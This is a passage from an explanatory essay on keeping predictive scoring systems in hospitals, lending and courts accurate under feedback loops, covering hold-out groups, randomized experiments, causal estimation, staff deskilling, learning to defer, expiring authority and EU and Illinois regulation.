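Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to choose the hold-out group. Drawing individual patients at random gives the most representative data, but asking for their consent would lose the people who refuse. Drawing whole hospitals or districts at random gives everyone in one place the same care, but care then depends on where a patient lives. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices best, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else.

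Randomized trials usually rely on equipoise, meaning that doctors don't know which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that a hold-out group lacks this justification. If the score has proved useful, the hospital is withholding something that works, and if it hasn't, the hospital has no reason to use the score at all. They still defend hold-out groups because, without one, the score gradually becomes less accurate for all patients. The hospital therefore has to weigh a small loss for a few people against a growing loss for everyone.

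That seems to concede too much. Evidence that a score was useful in 2020 is weaker evidence that it is useful in 2026, after patients, treatments and staff have changed. As the evidence ages, some uncertainty returns, which restores some of the usual case for a trial.

Whether a hold-out group is acceptable also depends on the illness. Chislett and colleagues think one could be justified for SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors receive the scores monthly and treat them as one consideration among many, so withholding a score is unlikely to do immediate harm. For the Epic sepsis alert, where minutes can matter and patients may be too ill to consent, the researchers call a hold-out group a "gross violation" of research ethics.

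Their verdict on Epic is based on the assumption that the alert gives doctors valuable information, but in the Michigan study the early version did no better than chance before staff had begun to act. Withholding such an alert would have done patients little harm, but a hospital that refused on principle to withhold it might never have found that out. Testing the system silently before switching on the alerts avoids this dilemma, because nobody loses a tool they already have.

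Introducing a tool gradually can also provide a comparison without withdrawing it from any site. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the tool, in a random order. Chislett and colleagues mention one in Wales, where researchers studied the introduction of an emergency-admission score in primary care. The comparison ends when the last site gets the tool, so it can justify granting authority but can't keep the evidence current afterwards.

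### Letting chance decide close cases

A lender doesn't need to randomize every decision. Suppose a bank gains $250 when a customer repays a loan and loses $1,000 when one defaults. If the probability of default is p, the expected profit is

250(1 − p) − 1,000p = 250 − 1,250p,

which is zero at a risk of 20 percent. The bank therefore rejects anyone above 20 percent. Approving someone at 25 percent costs it $62.50 on average, while approving someone at 60 percent costs $500. Experiments are cheapest near the threshold, where the bank has little to lose by being wrong.

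If 1,000 applicants a year have a predicted default risk of about 25 percent, the bank might approve a random 100 of them at an expected cost of $6,250. If only 15 default, the bank has good reason to think it is turning away profitable customers, because a result that low would occur only about 1 percent of the time if the model's 25 percent were correct. A payment company can test its fraud filter the same way by letting through a small random share of the payments it would block. To estimate the fraud rate among all the payments the filter flags for blocking, it counts each of these payments 1/q times, where q is the probability of letting that payment through.

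These experiments provide outcomes that are missing because of selective labels, but only for the cases they include. If the bank never approves anyone above 30 percent, it learns nothing about applicants at 60 percent. It also wouldn't satisfy the theorem on randomization and honest reports, which requires every option to have some chance of being chosen.

Lenders and payment companies bear most of the losses from their own experiments and can usually measure them in money. A court that released a random share of high-risk defendants would endanger possible victims, and one that jailed a random share of low-risk defendants would deprive them of liberty for the sake of better data. A hospital that withheld treatment by lottery would face similar objections. Random assignment is easier to justify when a service is scarce. If a hospital has two monitoring places left and six patients with nearly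 equal scores, it must refuse four of them anyway, and a lottery is arguably fairer than relying on differences too small to mean anything.

Courts and hospitals can also learn something without randomizing by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off, as the Wisconsin study did with students near the cut-off for a risk label. This works only where the outcome can be observed on both sides of the cut-off, as it can for graduation but not for bail.

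### Estimating the effect from ordinary records

Hospitals that don't want to withhold anything can try to estimate what would have happened without the system. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) reviews the causal methods for doing this and when each fails.

One approach is to reweight the records, as described earlier for bail, so that each untreated patient represents similar patients who received treatment. This has the same weakness as it did for bail. If nurses skip patients who look well, and the records don't show how patients look, the hospital will underestimate the risk patients face without treatment.

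Sepsis adds a complication because treatment and measurement alternate. An alert leads to antibiotics, which change the patient's vital signs, which influence the next alert and the next treatment. Ordinary regression gives biased estimates here because the vital signs are both a result of earlier treatment and a reason for later treatment. Marginal structural models handle this by weighting each patient according to how likely their whole sequence of treatments was. Another method, the parametric g-formula, models how patients' conditions develop and then simulates a policy the hospital didn't follow. If the simulation is accurate, it could estimate, for example, how many patients would have died if the hospital had kept version 1.0 of its sepsis model instead of switching to version 1.1 in June.

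Fosset and colleagues warn against weighting when treatment is nearly automatic, because a few untreated patients then have to represent everyone. The method therefore works less well as a system gains authority and the hospital needs it more.

It also requires the hospital to record what staff did because of the score. Chislett and colleagues doubt that any part of the health system yet collects enough data for this. A surgeon who looked at a patient's risk score before deciding to operate may not know how much it influenced the decision. Chislett and colleagues conclude that hold-out groups may be the only workable way to update a score that changes outcomes.

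### Testing whether predictions change outcomes at all

An organisation may not know whether it has this problem. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a check they call intervention testing, which assigns people high-risk or low-risk predictions by coin toss. The two groups are then alike on average, so a difference in their outcomes that is too large for chance must come from the predictions. Comparing people the model itself rated as high-risk and low-risk can't show this, because its ratings are meant to separate people who already differ.

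Let α₁ be the share of people who have the outcome when they receive a positive prediction, and α₀ the share when they receive a negative one. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

The table applies this formula to some of the invented hospital figures.

| Situation | Outcome rates in the two groups | People needed in each group |
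|---|---|---|
| Staff treat every flagged patient | 60% and 30% | 21 |
| Staff treat one flagged patient in ten | 60% and 57% | 2,070 |
| The outcome is rare and the effect small | 10% and 8% | 1,570 |

These numbers are too low for planning a test. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the formula from average results, so a test of exactly this size would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting the effect 80 percent of the time takes roughly twice as many people. However, the effects in the table that are hardest to detect are also the least likely to ruin the training data.

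Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for situations in which an organisation can't collect enough cases to detect an effect. They mostly tested their method on ordinary data sets to which they had added artificial effects. Their one real example comes from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had displayed some recommended items in random positions. Position had a detectable effect on clicks for men's items (p = 0.014) but not for women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small, and clicks were so rare, that it was detectable in only 52 percent of random samples of 100,000 men's recommendations. A position on a web page isn't really a prediction, so the example is better evidence about sample sizes than about advisory systems.

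The test also relies on predictions affecting everyone in roughly the same way. If a high-risk label helped half of the students who received it and discouraged the other half equally, the overall graduation rate would not change and the test would detect no effect. The test can therefore show that predictions affect outcomes, but it can't rule out an effect.

In a hospital, random predictions would be harder to justify than a hold-out group, because nurses would get false alarms about healthy patients and false reassurance about sick ones, which is worse than getting no score. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate if an effect is too subtle to detect without costly or unethical testing and no other method can detect it. A hospital does have another method, since it can compare patients whose scores doctors saw with patients whose scores they didn't see,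 without giving anyone a false number.

### Practice without the system

Hold-out groups preserve information about outcomes, but people also need practice to catch the system's errors. Airlines have dealt with this problem longer than hospitals have. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised them to encourage manual flying in training and, when conditions are suitable, on ordinary flights, because constant use of the autopilot does not reinforce pilots' manual skills.

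The earlier study of pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator suggests that pilots should practise tracking their position and recognising failed instruments as well as handling the controls. For a nurse, the equivalent would be to examine patients before seeing their scores, including patients the software is likely to rate as safe. If the nurse also wrote down an estimate each time, the hospital could compare the estimates with the scores and notice if the nurse's judgement was getting worse.

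Periods without the system may not be enough to maintain staff's skills. The Polish colonoscopy centres used AI only on some days, and detection still fell on the days without it. Simulated cases let staff practise unaided without withholding the system's help from real patients. They can also include planted errors, which is useful if the real system fails too rarely for staff to see many of its mistakes.

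To find out whether practice works, researchers have to follow people over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how users' behaviour changes as they get used to it. They recommend measuring four effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of doctors would make correct decisions at the following rates:

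| Doctors' experience | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the AI | 80% |
| Are using it for the first time | 86% |
| Have used it for a year and still have it | 84% |
| Have used it for a year and have just lost it | 74% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 6 points. The habituation effect is the change as doctors get used to the AI, here a loss of 2 points, perhaps because they check it less. The global effect is the sum of these two, a gain of 4 points over never having had the AI. The skilling effect is the difference between doctors who have just lost the AI and doctors who never had it, here a loss of 6 points. An ordinary trial that gave half the doctors the AI for a year would measure the 4-point gain but miss the loss of skill.

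Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four. Some doctors have the AI throughout the trial and some never have it. Others start using it at staggered, randomly assigned times, and a last group begins with it and loses it at staggered times. Each group is smaller than in a simple trial of the same size, so the estimate of the global effect is less precise. Wang and Baiocchi support the design with mathematics and simulations. They assume that the algorithm stays the same during the trial and that doctors don't influence one another, though the second assumption would be hard to guarantee on a shared ward.

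Their analysis shows a weakness in hold-out groups. If a hospital hides the scores of randomly chosen patients, the doctors who treat those patients are still used to having scores. In the table, the hospital would be comparing 84 percent with 74 percent and would credit the AI with a 10-point gain, when the true gain over never having had it is 4. The more skill the doctors lose, the more valuable the AI appears, and the stronger the case for giving it more authority seems. The 10-point figure is right for deciding whether to switch the AI off tomorrow, but not for judging whether adopting it was a good idea or whether another hospital should adopt it.

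A hospital can avoid this by holding out whole wards, including their staff, but it then needs more patients. People on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient there adds less information. Suppose the hospital holds out ten wards of 100 patients each, and the correlation between patients on the same ward is 0.02. The standard formula multiplies the variance by 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98. The 1,000 patients provide as much information as about 336 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.95 to 1.6 percentage points.

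### Deciding case by case who decides

Some systems use an approach called learning to defer, in which the model passes a case to a human expert when the expert's chance of being correct on it is higher than the model's confidence in its own best answer. Most versions assume that the expert's accuracy never changes.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, drop that assumption. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity fell from 82.74 percent early in the morning to 71.70 percent late in the morning, which raises false alarms from about 173 to 283 per 1,000 healthy women. In their method, a neural network adjusts how many cases to hand over to the expert based on whether the expert's recent answers were correct. In tests on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it did better than a version that ignored time.

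These tests used simulated experts, though for the everyday images their accuracy followed patterns from real people. The drift in the medical test took place over a working week, so the results don't show that the method would work over years of gradual deskilling.

The method also has a selective labels problem. Mou and colleagues point out that the system gets evidence on whether an expert is right only from the cases it sends to that expert. If a tired radiologist makes several mistakes, the system may stop sending them cases, and it then has no new evidence once the radiologist has rested. Over months, a radiologist who got few cases would also get little practice, so a low estimate of their skill could become true. Sending every expert some cases at random would help with both problems, though whoever is currently less accurate would then decide a few more cases. The hospital should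 choose the share of cases sent at random, because a system that decides who handles each case already has a good deal of authority.

### Authority that expires

An organisation can also limit the authority it grants. Fosset and colleagues recommend five stages for hospital models: testing on past records, checking that the system fits into daily work, a pilot at one centre, a randomized trial at several centres, and monitoring after deployment. A low-risk model that others have already validated could skip the pilot and the randomized trial. The stages after the first provide evidence about how people use the system and, later, what happens to patients, neither of which can be learned from accuracy on past records.

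Fosset and colleagues also propose how a hospital should respond when something goes wrong later. If calibration drifts within limits the hospital set beforehand and patients seem unaffected, the hospital keeps monitoring the model. If predictions get worse for a vulnerable group, it runs a new trial that measures both the model's performance and patients' outcomes. If the model fails badly, or doctors adopt a new definition of the disease, the hospital suspends the model until a full trial shows that it works. They illustrate the plan with a hypothetical sepsis model.

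In that illustration, the model's calibration gets worse for patients aged 70 and over, so the hospital turns off their alerts while engineers recalibrate the model. The new version then runs silently for seven days before alerts resume. While the alerts are off, these patients serve as a temporary hold-out group whose records are not influenced by the model's alerts. But seven days may be too short to learn much. If 200 older patients pass through in a week and 10 percent deteriorate, the standard error of that rate is about 2 percentage points for the whole group and much larger at any particular level of risk.

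Monitoring of this kind depends on someone noticing a problem and being willing to act on it. With an expiry date, the system loses its authority unless someone produces fresh evidence, so the arrangement ends if the board does nothing. This addresses the institutional problem more directly than any statistical method, since a regulator that depends on a system will rarely volunteer to remove it. But the deadline is not credible if the hospital could not run for a month without the software, because its board would then renew the authority regardless of the evidence. Regular periods without the software make expiry more credible and can also provide the data for the renewal decision.

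The renewal test should also be as demanding as the original one. If the hospital first granted authority after a six-month silent test but renews it because last year's predictions matched last year's outcomes, the hospital is relying on a match that the system helped produce.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains versions of several of these safeguards for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards had appeared. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

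*Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible, but only in systems that "continue to learn" after release. A risk score that never changes falls outside this duty, even if doctors act on it and alter the outcomes. It is less clear whether the duty would cover a model like Wisconsin's, which the state retrained once a year. The article also requires every high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life. This might cover more cases because feedback loops can cause distribution shift, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out. But a model can keep its measured accuracy while patients do worse, so a test of consistent accuracy would not always reveal the harm.

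*Article 14* of the AI Act requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, and to override or stop the system. Awareness may not help much, since doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when its advice contained errors. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the duty will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on developers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

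Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes closer to what an overseer needs, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors or could still do the work unaided. Organisations must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum would be too short for a system like Wisconsin's, whose predictions about 8th-grade students take at least four years to check.

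The Act has a form of expiring authority. Under *Article 44*, certificates from approved outside assessors last at most five years for Annex I systems and four years for Annex III systems, and renewal requires a new assessment. However, *Article 43* lets developers assess their own systems in every Annex III category except biometrics, so a credit-scoring system or a policing tool generally needs no certificate that could expire.

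From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its safety framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that California and New York have no such requirement. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The developer still hires the auditor, much as bond issuers hire rating agencies, so an auditor may worry about losing next year's contract.

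The Illinois law is mainly about catastrophic risks. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries could matter if a developer gives its models authority over its own research. But the audits examine developers, not the hospitals, banks and courts that use their models. A developer could pass every audit even if a hospital that relied on its model had no hold-out group and no nurses who could work without the model.
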